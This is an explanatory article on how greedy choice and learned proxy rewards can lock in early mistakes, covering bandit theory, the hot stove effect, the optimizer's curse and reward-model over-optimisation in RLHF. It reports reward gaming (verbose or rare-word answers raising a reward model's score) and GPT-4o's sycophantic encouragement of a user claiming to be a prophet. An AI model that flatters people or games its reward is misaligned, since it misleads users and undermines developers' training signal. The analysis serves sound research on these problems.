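# How Greedy Optimisation of Learned Proxy Rewards Can Lock In Early Mistakes

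## Greedy choice, learned rewards and lock-in

In machine learning, a greedy learner is a program that always takes the option with the highest score so far. It updates an option's score only when it takes that option. One unlucky early result can therefore make the program abandon a good option before it has enough evidence to judge it, and the score then stays wrong because the program never tries the option again. The usual example is choosing among slot machines. The same concern now applies to language models, because developers train them against scores that are themselves learned from a limited number of human judgements, and some of those scores are wrong from the start.

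A greedy learner can lock in an early mistake even when choosing between just two slot machines. Suppose the better machine pays 1 with probability 0.9, the worse pays 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise pay 0. The learner, who doesn't know these probabilities, tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average payout. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) use this example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* and put the chance of failing to find the better machine at 0.01 or more.

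The better machine returns 0 on its one trial with probability 0.1, and the worse machine returns 1 on its one trial with probability 0.1, so both happen together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The averages are then 0 for the better machine and 1 for the worse, so the learner plays the worse machine. Its average falls because it mostly returns 0, but the first 1 stays in the sum. After *n* plays the average is therefore at least 1/*n*, which is always above 0. The better machine's average could change only if the learner played it again, which never happens because the worse machine's average is always higher.

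Over the next 1,000 plays, this learner collects a total reward of about 100, when it could have collected about 900. By then its estimate for the worse machine has correctly settled near 0.1, but it keeps playing that machine because its estimate for the better one still rests on a single pull.

I said "or more" because ties add slightly to the chance of failure. In 9% of runs both machines return 0 at first, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. By the same 1/*n* argument, it then stays for good with whichever machine pays out first. If the learner breaks ties with a coin toss, that is the worse machine one time in ten, which adds 0.009 to the chance of failure. In 81% of runs the better machine returns 1 and the worse returns 0, and greedy choice makes no further mistakes.

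The odds look worse when one option has a fixed payoff. In this example, the first machine always pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. After one trial each, the second machine's average is 0 with probability 1/4, and the learner then chooses the first machine forever. The learner also abandons the second machine if it pays 1, 0, 0, because its average falls to 1/3. If ties go to the second machine, the total probability that the learner ends up on the worse machine is 1/3.

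None of this would happen to a program that learned from a data set somebody else had collected. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes that kind of learning from a bandit problem (the technical name for a choice among such machines), where the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes, so earning well now competes with finding out more. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability when the learner starts with many samples instead of a single trial.

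### Options, estimates and policies

An *option* is anything the learner can choose, such as a slot machine (an "arm" in bandit research) or a whole answer from a language model. An *estimate* is the number the learner currently assigns to an option, such as the 0 for the machine that really pays 0.9 on average. *Greedy choice* means always taking the option with the highest estimate and never deliberately trying the others. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that "greedy" is computer scientists' usual word for picking what is best in the short term.

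A *policy* is the rule the learner uses to choose. Greedy choice and tossing a coin between the two machines are both policies. Training changes a language model's policy, which is a probability distribution over possible answers to each question. For example, the model might give one answer with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.001.

### Rewards that someone had to learn

Each play of a slot machine pays out exactly what the learner ought to maximise, so the learner's only problem is too few plays. The *true reward* is the score an option would get if someone judged it exactly as intended. For an answer to a medical question, that might be how correct and useful the answer is to the person who asked. Nobody can supply that score for every answer a model could give. In the formal set-up of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026),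 the learner never observes the true reward.

Developers therefore optimise a *proxy reward*, an imperfect score used in place of the true one. An example is the share of users who click a thumbs-up button, which goes up when answers are useful but also when they are merely pleasant.

A *reward model* is a proxy reward that a program has learned from data, usually from human comparisons. People look at two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A language model with an extra numerical output then learns to score answers so that the preferred ones come out higher. The standard formula linking scores to preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer *i* to answer *j* as

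$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)/\beta}}$$

where *r* is an answer's score and β sets how noisy the judgements are. With β = 1, equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of zero, or a negative one, has no meaning by itself.

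Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about tomorrow's presentation. If people preferred a warm reply to a brusque one in the comparisons, the reward model will tend to score warmth higher, and the trained model will reply more warmly, including to users unlike anyone in the comparisons.

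The greedy choice is clearest in "best-of-*n*" sampling, where the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested both this method and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is more gradual, because it shifts probability toward answers that scored well and can leave some probability on all the others for a long time. So "greedy" only loosely describes a language model in training, and how far the slot-machine arithmetic applies depends on the training method.

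### What counts as lock-in

*Lock-in* is a wrong ranking of options that persists because the learner's own choices never produce the evidence that would correct it.

The definition concerns rankings because a wrong estimate alone can be harmless. In the 81% of runs where the better machine pays on its first play and the worse one does not, the learner never plays the worse machine again and keeps estimating its value as 0 instead of 0.1. This error also lasts forever, but it does no harm because the learner still ranks the two machines correctly. This is ordinary convergence on the right option. The unlucky learner behaves the same way, playing one machine endlessly and ignoring the other, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the ignored machine would have paid.

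The missing evidence matters just as much, because the mistake persists only if the learner never plays the better machine again. In the unlucky run, a single forced play of that machine would pay out nine times in ten and raise its average from 0 to 1/2. By then the worse machine's average is usually close to 0.1, so greedy choice would return to the better one.

Sometimes a bad choice does produce the correcting evidence. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, mention the case where a learner knows in advance what the two average payouts add up to. If it knows that they sum to 1, then watching one machine sink toward 0.1 is also watching the other rise toward 0.9, and it switches without ever having explored on purpose. (They go on to prove which problems have this kind of escape and which do not.)

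The harm from lock-in depends on how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. A learner permanently stuck on an option with a reward of 0.89 instead of 0.90 loses very little. Jedor and colleagues give their two-machine example while defending greedy choice. They find it hard to beat when there are many options and little time, because the learner then quickly finds an option nearly as good as the best.

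A *stall* is a long but finite stay at a mediocre option. If the rule is changed so that each play has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to the machine the learner ranks lower, the unlucky learner will wait 1,000 plays on average before it tries the better machine again, and will then most likely recover. More often than not, someone who watched only the first 500 plays would be unable to tell this from lock-in. Experiments on neural networks have the same problem because every training run is finite. A flat stretch could be a stall, so a claim that it is permanent needs either a proof or an explanation of why the learner cannot get the evidence that would correct its mistake.

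*Over-optimisation* is a different failure, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stops rising or falls. Definitions vary slightly. Aouad and colleagues, for example, define it strictly as a regime where more proxy reward means less true reward, but they also describe performance that only levels off.

Gao and colleagues measured how optimising against a learned reward affects the true reward, without paying for large numbers of human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ("gold") reward. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The team then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even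 though the small models' scores kept rising. The design is limited because a reward model is not a person, but it provides a true reward that can be measured directly.

That result does not require an early mistake about an untried option. If a reward model scores long-winded answers one point too high, a learner could try every kind of answer a thousand times, estimate each proxy score to three decimal places, and still end up long-winded, because every long-winded answer gets the same undeserved point. More trials of the neglected option cure lock-in, but they do not reduce over-optimisation while the proxy stays the same. Lock-in begins when the learner underrates an option and avoids it, whereas over-optimisation occurs when the learner repeatedly picks options that the proxy overrates. Lambert's examples of such overrated options are verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more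 helpful, and strings of rare words that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model.

Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new questions, but the proxy was the wrong thing to optimise.

The two failures can still occur together in one system. Suppose the only short answers in the first batch of comparisons happen to be poor ones, and the reward model learns to give all short answers low scores. Training then makes the language model stop writing them. The developers later collect comparisons of its newer outputs and update the reward model, but those outputs include no short answers, so judges never have the chance to prefer a good one. That would be lock-in in the exact sense, with a learned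 reward in place of a slot machine's record. This case is hypothetical, and a single short answer in the new batch might begin to undo the lock-in.

### Two meanings of "early wrong values"

People who worry about mistakes early in training sometimes say a system may get stuck with the wrong "values", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In reinforcement learning, a value is usually a number that predicts how much reward will follow from an option or a situation. The 0 beside the better slot machine is a wrong value in this sense, and *estimate* is a plainer name for it. When people talk about a person's values, they mean what that person cares about. The closest equivalent in a trained system is its *goal*, meaning what it acts to bring about. For instance, a model whose judges early in training were easily flattered might come to pursue approval for its own sake, and continue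 to do so after flattery stopped earning any reward.

A single piece of behaviour will often fit both descriptions. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it replied with encouragement. The training scores may have overrated agreeable answers, which is the kind of explanation Lambert favours, or the model may have had something more like an aim of pleasing people. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which is right, but the two explanations predict different results if the developers corrected the scores.

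Results about estimates do not automatically apply to goals. The proof for the slot machines depends on the learner keeping a separate record for each machine, which changes only when the learner plays that machine. A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all of its answers, so training on one answer also shifts the probabilities of others, and a correction or a new mistake can affect an answer the model never gave. More trials would also move an estimate toward a fact about the world, such as the 0.9 that the better machine really pays, but there is no such fact for a goal. Neither the 1% failure rate nor a learner's recovery from wrong estimates is therefore evidence about whether networks keep or lose the goals they form early. Finding that out requires experiments on trained networks.

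## Why an underestimated option may never be tried again

Greedy choice can correct an overestimate but leave an underestimate in place. Suppose a customer visits two cafés once each, and both deserve 7 out of 10. The first has a good day and gets a 9, while the second has a bad day and gets a 5. The customer goes back to the first café, where the next ten meals are worth 7 each, so its average falls to (9 + 70)/11, or about 7.2. That is still higher than the second café's 5, so the customer keeps choosing the first. Both first impressions were wrong by two points, but the customer returned only to the overrated café, so only that estimate was corrected.

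If the second café really deserves an 8, the same events leave the customer eating worse meals permanently, because the first café's average settles near 7 and never drops to 5.

Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the "hot stove effect" in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses the effect to explain why people avoid risks and mistrust each other. A risky option with the same average payoff as a safe one will sometimes start badly, and someone who then drops it looks afraid of risk, although they only followed their experience. Similarly, people find out whether a stranger is honest only if they trust the stranger, so someone who wrongly refuses never learns of the mistake. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning attribute people's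 excessive suspicion of others to this one-sided feedback.

The effect can occur even when the reasoning is sound. The café customer calculates both averages correctly, and the problem comes entirely from which meals those averages include.

### Trying an option less often

The café customer stops going to the second café altogether, but a low opinion often just leads people to choose an option less often. A firm that prefers graduates of university A may still hire a few from university B when too few of A's graduates accept its offers. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias persists even when the less favoured option is still chosen occasionally.

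In his example, an option's payoffs vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise it takes only one more. It then averages all its samples. The expected average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average.

For example, a learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2 and takes ten more samples, which add nothing on average, so its final average is about 2/12, or 0.17. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 has a total of −2 and takes only one more sample, so its final average is about −2/3, or −0.67. The two starts are equally likely and equally wrong, but the later samples correct much more of the first learner's error.

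Denrell proved that, for any payoff distribution, the final average is too low in expectation whenever a better start leads to a larger second sample. If the learner instead takes more samples after a bad start, the final average is too high in expectation. Noisier payoffs increase this bias. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected error in the same example is −0.705. Giving more weight to recent payoffs doesn't remove the bias.

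A more sophisticated Bayesian learner only partly avoids this problem. It starts from a prior belief about what options typically pay and lets a small sample change that belief only a little. Averaged over many such learners, the beliefs are unbiased. But Denrell also showed that, when the prior and the payoffs both follow bell curves, most of these learners finish with a belief below the prior average. Learners who start with a high opinion collect a lot of evidence, so their opinions change and some fall below the average, while those who start with a low opinion collect little and mostly keep it. The average belief is still unbiased because a minority of learners with larger overestimates balances the majority who are too low.

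This is still not lock-in, because the bias shrinks to nothing as samples of the neglected option accumulate.

### How often greedy choice gets stuck

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) worked out how likely greedy choice is to stop sampling the better option. They modelled a stream of customers who each buy one of two products. Every customer sees all earlier results, picks a product for their own benefit, and adds a success or a failure to the shared record. If everyone picks the product with the higher average, the customers together behave exactly like one greedy learner. The record starts with *N*₀ results for each product. The learning fails completely if no customer ever picks the better product.

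Lock-in can happen when all *N*₀ initial results of the better product are failures. If the product succeeds half the time and *N*₀ = 100, the probability of this is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If this were the only way lock-in could happen, a modest amount of initial data would make it too rare to matter.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that when the two success rates differ by no more than roughly 1/√*N*₀, the chance of complete failure is at least a constant times 1/√*N*₀. With 100 initial results, 1/√*N*₀ is 0.1. This indicates the scale but is not the probability itself, because the constant depends on how close the success rates may come to 0 or 1, and the theorem does not give its value. When the gap is wider, the guaranteed minimum chance falls quickly, because the initial data are then usually enough to identify the better product.

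The proof combines two unlucky events. First, the better product's initial average falls slightly below the worse product's true success rate, which isn't unusual when the rates are close. Second, the worse product's average never drops as low as the better product's initial average, however many customers buy it. This is possible because an average fluctuates less as results accumulate. The chance that it stays above a given line forever is at least proportional to the distance between that line and the true rate, so a line about 1/√*N*₀ below the true rate gives a chance of about that size. The two events are independent because they concern different products, so their probabilities multiply.

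A second theorem in the same work gives a bound with no unknown constant. It applies to a Bayesian learner that always picks the option with the higher expected reward, when the true average rewards are drawn from the learner's prior. If the learner initially expects an average reward of 0.6 from option A and 0.5 from option B, the probability that it never tries B, however long it runs, is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

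A's expected lead over B starts at 0.1. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, since it would already have moved them. The lead therefore still averages 0.1 across all possible histories if we measure it when the learner first tries B, or at the end if it never does. In every history where the learner tries B, the lead has fallen to 0 or less by that moment, so the histories where it never tries B must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. The lead cannot exceed 1, so those histories have a total probability of at least 0.1.

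Never trying B is a mistake only if B is better. Banihashem and colleagues therefore assumed that the prior gives some probability to every pair of payoffs. B is then the better option in some fixed share of the histories where the learner ignores it, and the learner's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of choices it makes.

### Pessimistic and optimistic choosers

People don't always judge a product by its plain average. To allow for this, Banihashem and colleagues gave each product a range of believable success rates,

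$$\text{average} \pm \sqrt{\eta / n}$$

where *n* is the number of results on record and η (eta) sets how wide the range is. With η = 2, the range contains the true rate at least 96% of the time, and after 100 results it extends 0.14 on either side. An optimist judges each product by the top of its range and a pessimist by the bottom.

Pessimism of any degree leaves the same minimum chance of failure as plain averages do, as long as the initial record is large enough relative to η. The neglected product's range stays wide because it gets no new results, while the popular product's range narrows. After 100 results for the neglected product and 10,000 for the popular one, a pessimist with η = 2 subtracts 0.14 from the neglected product's estimate and only 0.014 from the popular one's.

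An optimist adds those amounts instead, which gives the neglected product a larger bonus and makes up for a moderately unlucky start. The proven minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as η grows, and a matching theorem about optimists shows that this minimum can't be raised much. Any fixed amount of optimism still leaves some risk, because a bad enough start puts the top of the neglected product's range below its rival's, and then nothing changes that range. To remove the risk, the bonus must grow as more choices are made, with η proportional to the logarithm of the number of choices. UCB1, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, uses a bonus on that scale.

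It isn't necessary for everyone to be an optimist. Suppose a share *q* of customers, arriving at random, are optimists, and the rest judge products in any way that stays within the range, pessimism included. Leaving out a factor that depends only on the gap Δ between the two success rates, the expected total loss over *T* customers is then at most of the order of

$$T e^{-\Omega(\eta)} + \frac{\eta}{q\,\Delta}$$

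where Ω(η) stands for at least some constant times η. The share *q* appears only in the second term, which does not grow with *T*. If one customer in twenty is an optimist, that term is twenty times larger than if everyone were, but it's a cost that the group pays once.

This works because everybody sees the same record. Optimists can buy the worse product only so often before its range becomes too narrow to attract them. They then buy the better one, and each purchase narrows its range too. Eventually the bottom of the better product's range lies above the top of the worse product's, and at that point the pessimists switch as well. In the proof, this takes about 64η/Δ² purchases of the better product. With η = 2 and a gap of 0.2 that is 3,200, and the proof allows for twice as many optimists to arrive, which at one in twenty means about 128,000 customers. These are worst-case figures, and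 the real process may well be much faster. For a single program, the equivalent would be to use optimistic estimates on a random one in twenty of its choices. (Optimism about scores from a reward model raises further problems.)

Banihashem and colleagues also simulated the process, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 choices each. The two products had success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 in one set of runs, and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other. Many runs settled on the worse product, and more did so when the choosers were more pessimistic. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets the same minimum chance of failure for pessimists as for everyone else, but no maximum. More optimism reduced the failures, but some still occurred in runs of 10,000 choices.

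### What one option's results reveal about another

In these theorems, apart from the Bayesian one, customers learn nothing about one product from results for the other. Slivkins and colleagues studied the case where they do. In their model, the learner knows in advance which combinations of average payoffs are possible. At each step, it uses least squares to find the possible combination that best fits all its data, then takes the option with the highest average payoff in that combination.

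Whether this learner can get stuck depends on what they call a *decoy*. A decoy is a possible but false combination of payoffs whose best option is really an inferior one, and which gets that option's payoff exactly right. In symbols,

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*)$$

where *f*\* gives the true average payoffs, *a*\* is the truly best option, *f*<sub>dec</sub> is the decoy and *a*<sub>dec</sub> is the option that would be best if the decoy were true. A learner that has settled on a decoy plays the inferior option, gets just the payoff it predicted, and so has no reason to change.

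A problem is *self-identifiable* if knowing any inferior option's exact average payoff would be enough to prove that the option is inferior. This is the same as having no decoys.

The earlier case of two options with a known total payoff is self-identifiable. Suppose the total is 1, A really pays 0.3 and B really pays 0.7. A decoy would have to make A the best option while keeping its payoff at 0.3. But B would then have to pay 0.7, which is more than A pays, so there is no decoy. If the learner doesn't know the total, "A pays 0.3 and B pays 0.2" is a possible combination, and it is a decoy.

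Suppose each play returns 1 or 0, and the first play of A returns 1 while the first play of B returns 0. A greedy learner then chooses A, which now returns 0 three times in a row. If the learner doesn't know that the two expected payoffs sum to 1, it estimates 1/4 for A and 0 for B, and it will stay with A forever. If it does know, it estimates A's payoff as *m* and B's as 1 − *m*, choosing *m* to minimise 4(*m* − 0.25)² + (1 − *m*)². This gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the learner switches to B even though B's only result so far was a 0. If A's failures came more slowly, the switch would only take longer.

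Slivkins and colleagues proved that this distinction decides the matter whenever there are finitely many options and finitely many possible combinations. Their Theorem 3 concerns *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses by not always taking the best option. If a problem with *K* options is self-identifiable, greedy choice has an expected regret after *t* choices of at most

$$T_0 + (K/\Gamma)^2 \cdot O(\log t)$$

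where *T*₀ is the number of initial samples. The symbol Γ stands for the smallest non-zero difference between an option's true payoff and the payoff that any other possible combination assigns to it. A logarithm grows so slowly that the average loss per choice goes to zero. If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one sample of each option, then with some positive probability it takes the decoy's favourite option at every later step. Its expected regret then grows in proportion to *t*.

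The proof of the first half shows that greedy choice cannot keep taking an inferior option. After roughly *K*/Γ² plays, that option's average is within Γ/2 of its true payoff. Any combination that assigns it a different payoff then fits the data worse than the true combination does, so the learner can only select combinations that have this option's payoff right. Because the problem is self-identifiable, the option is not the best one in any of those combinations, and greedy choice stops taking it.

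For the second half, Slivkins and colleagues show that a particular run of bad luck has a positive probability. The single initial sample of every other option lands within a small distance of what the decoy predicts for it, and the average payoff of the decoy's favourite option stays close to its true value from then on. Under these two conditions the decoy always fits the data best, so the learner always takes the decoy's favourite option. The second condition needs little bad luck, since averages normally settle near the true value. All of the misleading evidence comes from the initial samples of the other options, which the learner never tries again.

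The word "fails" applies even though the probability in the second half may be tiny, because expected regret still grows in proportion to *t*. The proof guarantees only that this probability is at least e to the power of −*O*(*K*/Γ²), with Γ now measured from the decoy. For two options and Γ = 0.1, *K*/Γ² is 200. If the unknown constant were 1, the guaranteed probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for anyone ever to see such a failure. The actual probability can be far higher, and is about one in a hundred for the slot machines that pay 0.9 and 0.1. Slivkins and colleagues concede that their bound may be very low and name better ones as an open problem. The result of Banihashem and colleagues is more informative about the realistic chance of getting stuck, though it covers fewer kinds of problem.

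Knowing something about how payoffs relate is often not enough to rule out decoys. Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to +1 or −1. The payoff is 0.5 times the first setting plus 0.25 times the second, so the best setting is (+1, +1), which pays 0.75. The learner knows that the payoff is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. If it tries (+1, −1), it gets 0.25. Weights of 0.125 and −0.125 would give the same payoff, but would make (+1, −1) the best setting. These false weights are a decoy, and the learner can't rule them out by playing (+1, −1) again, however many times it does so. Slivkins and colleagues proved that decoys exist in almost all linear problems of this kind, almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar options have similar payoffs, and almost all problems where payoffs follow a polynomial curve.

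### The case for greedy choice

Greedy choice does much better when circumstances vary from one choice to the next. Suppose the first switch works at only 90% strength on some days, the second does on other days, and the learner can see which. With the setting (+1, −1), the true weights give average payoffs of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.20 on the first kind of day and 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275 on the second. The decoy's weights predict 0.2375 on both. The learner can therefore find out that the decoy is false without changing its setting, and it can solve for both weights from the two averages.

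Researchers call this a contextual bandit. Before each choice, the learner sees some features of the situation, such as who the user is, and the payoff depends on them. Slivkins and colleagues proved that there are no decoys when rewards are linear in the features and each option's features vary independently and in enough directions. Very small variations are enough, but they slow learning. In earlier work that Slivkins and colleagues cite, where random noise of size σ perturbs the features, the bound on greedy choice's regret after *T* choices is about √*T*/σ.

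Both conditions matter. If one option depends on a feature that no other option has, the learner can give that feature the wrong weight and never take the option that would correct it. If the learner knows only that similar situations have similar payoffs, decoys are common again however much the situations vary, because the learner can infer little about one option from the results of a very different one.

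A large number of good options also helps. Suppose there are 1,000 options with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the greedy learner tries each once. About 500 succeed. The learner then repeats one of these until it fails, which pulls its average below 1, and moves on to another with a perfect record. An option with a success rate of 0.3 fails within a play or two on average, while one with a rate of 0.99 lasts about 100 plays, so the learner spends little time on poor options even without deliberately exploring. It may lose the best option to a failure on the first play, but about 100 options have rates above 0.9, and most of those succeed on their first trial. Jedor and colleagues defend greedy choice on these grounds. With success rates spread like this, its average loss per choice approaches zero as the number of choices grows, provided the options far outnumber the square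 root of the number of choices.

Short horizons also favour greedy choice, because a learner needs time to recover the reward it loses by exploring. Suppose two options differ by 0.1 in average reward and greedy choice settles on the worse one with probability 0.1. It then loses 0.01 per choice on average. Telling the options apart takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 plays of each, and the 100 plays of the worse one lose 10. Greedy choice takes 1,000 choices to lose that much on average. A learner with only 200 choices would do better to skip the test, even though it might be stuck with the worse option for all 200.

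There are also non-statistical reasons not to explore. As Slivkins and colleagues point out, exploring disadvantages today's user for the benefit of later ones, which some people consider unfair. It makes a system more complicated to build and maintain. And where users choose for themselves, as in an online shop, the platform can't make them try a product they don't want. In the large-scale experiments that Slivkins and colleagues cite, exploration was needed in some settings, but greedy choice did well without it in others.

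Even so, the greedy algorithm's success on self-identifiable problems is little evidence of its merit. Slivkins and colleagues proved that on these problems the average loss also goes to zero for any algorithm that stops taking an option once the data have determined its payoff and shown it to be inferior. This requirement is very weak, because an algorithm can meet it without trying to find the best option quickly.

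### Learners who explore for their own benefit

The customers in the earlier model make one purchase each, so none of them can gain from experimenting. Real users often make several choices in a row. Someone who wants an image from an AI system may try a few prompts, keep the best result, and tell others what worked. These users have a selfish reason to explore, and if many of them explore even a little, that might be enough for an underestimated option to be tried again.

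An underestimated option does sometimes get tried. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* gives an example with two options that have fixed payoffs. Each user makes two choices and cares only about the better result, so the first user tries both options, and from then on everyone knows which is better.

The same work proves, however, that learning failures remain typical when payoffs are random. In its model, each user makes *m* choices between two options that succeed or fail at random. Users see the full record, start from the same prior beliefs, and plan their choices as well as possible for themselves. They may skip a choice, and each one they make carries a small penalty. For every fixed *m*, there is a positive probability that one option is better by a definite margin yet is chosen no more than a fixed number of times, however many users arrive. Expected regret therefore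 grows in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether users care about their total, best or worst result.

Longer episodes don't solve the problem. Suppose each user makes ten choices. Trying the neglected option first could improve at most nine later choices, so it's worthwhile only if the option is likely enough to be better than its record suggests. After a sufficiently bad run of early results, it isn't likely enough, and the user avoids the option. The next user starts with the same poor record and also has only nine later choices to improve. With more choices per user, it takes a worse run of early results to make the option not worth trying, but for any fixed number of choices, some finite run is bad enough.

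The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a run, and the model assumes that users see every earlier result. If the model describes real users even roughly, a platform can't rely on their curiosity to find the better option and would have to arrange some of the trials itself.

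## Frozen, retrained and self-supplied proxy rewards

More trials would correct a wrong estimate of a slot machine or a café, but not a mistake in a learned proxy reward. Whether that mistake persists depends on whether the proxy is ever retrained on new judgements, and on which answers those judgements cover.

Suppose a language model can give short, medium or long-winded answers, with true rewards of 7, 6 and 5 out of 10, but a reward model fitted to a few early comparisons scores them 4, 6 and 8. If the developers freeze the reward model, training moves the language model to long-winded answers and leaves it there, with a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 5.

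If they instead keep retraining the reward model on judgements of the language model's newest outputs, the score for long-winded answers falls to 5. Medium answers now score highest, at 6, so the language model switches to those, and the judges confirm that score. Short answers keep their score of 4 because the language model no longer writes any for the judges to see, so retraining can recover only one of the two lost points.

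| Error in the proxy | Frozen proxy | Proxy retrained only on outputs the learner chose |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | Persists, and optimisation steers the learner toward it | The learner chooses the option, judges see it, and its score comes down |
| Underestimate | Persists, and the learner avoids the option | Persists, because the learner avoids the option and judges never see it |

The right-hand column shows the hot stove effect with a reward model in place of a customer's memory. This pattern is a tendency and isn't guaranteed, because a real reward model doesn't keep a separate score for each style. When new judgements lower its scores for long-winded answers, its scores for short ones may rise or may also fall, depending on what the network learns from those judgements.

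Correcting an overestimate also requires the right comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. If both answers in every new pair are long-winded, the judges' choices show which long-winded answer is better, but not whether long-winded answers should score higher than other answers.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

A frozen proxy may contain as many underestimates as overestimates, but a learner that picks the highest score will mostly choose overestimated options. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. No single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three is +1 unless all three are too low, which has probability 1/8, so it averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, even though the chosen option is worth 0. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

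James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*. When the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment with three equal options is 0.85. It shrinks if the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then often belongs to an option that really is better. When the true values are 1 apart, the learner picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's article gave this last figure as 0.22, which they traced to an error in their simulation in a *Correction to* the article (2007). When the true values are 3 apart, the learner picks the best option 98% of the time and the disappointment drops to 0.07.

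This curse fades as a learner keeps playing a slot machine, but a frozen reward model's errors stay the same. In best-of-*n* sampling, an answer that wins because the reward model overrated it will get the same inflated score next time.

Errors of this sort make the proxy reward a poor forecast, but they don't by themselves make further optimisation harmful. Gao and colleagues worked out the case where the proxy reward equals the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

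$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The share is never negative, so the true reward should keep rising as long as the proxy reward does.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward eventually fell. They attributed this mainly to a second kind of error, which appears when optimisation produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the original comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. This rule works until the language model writes answers longer than any in the comparisons. After that, each added paragraph raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

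### How far developers can push a frozen proxy

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the rise and fall. They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took the square root of that as the distance *d*. The true ("gold") reward, counted from zero at the start, was close to

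$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-*n* sampling, and close to

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. In the best-of-*n* formula, the true reward peaks at a distance of α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

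Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger language model did not much change when the peak came.

Lambert reproduces an experiment from 2022 that comes closer to real human judgements. Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Comparing the two reward models only catches errors that the two halves of the data don't share. If the judges in both halves favoured confident answers that were wrong, both reward models would favour them too.

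Developers can also train a language model directly on human comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation still occurs. With GPT-4's verdicts substituted for the true reward, the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Adding a correction for answer length to the training objective didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

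Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. It doesn't always happen, at least outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran about 30,000 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids that a program crosses one square at a time. They paired a random true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised the proxies increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That percentage depends on their mix of proxies, some of which were almost identical to the true reward.

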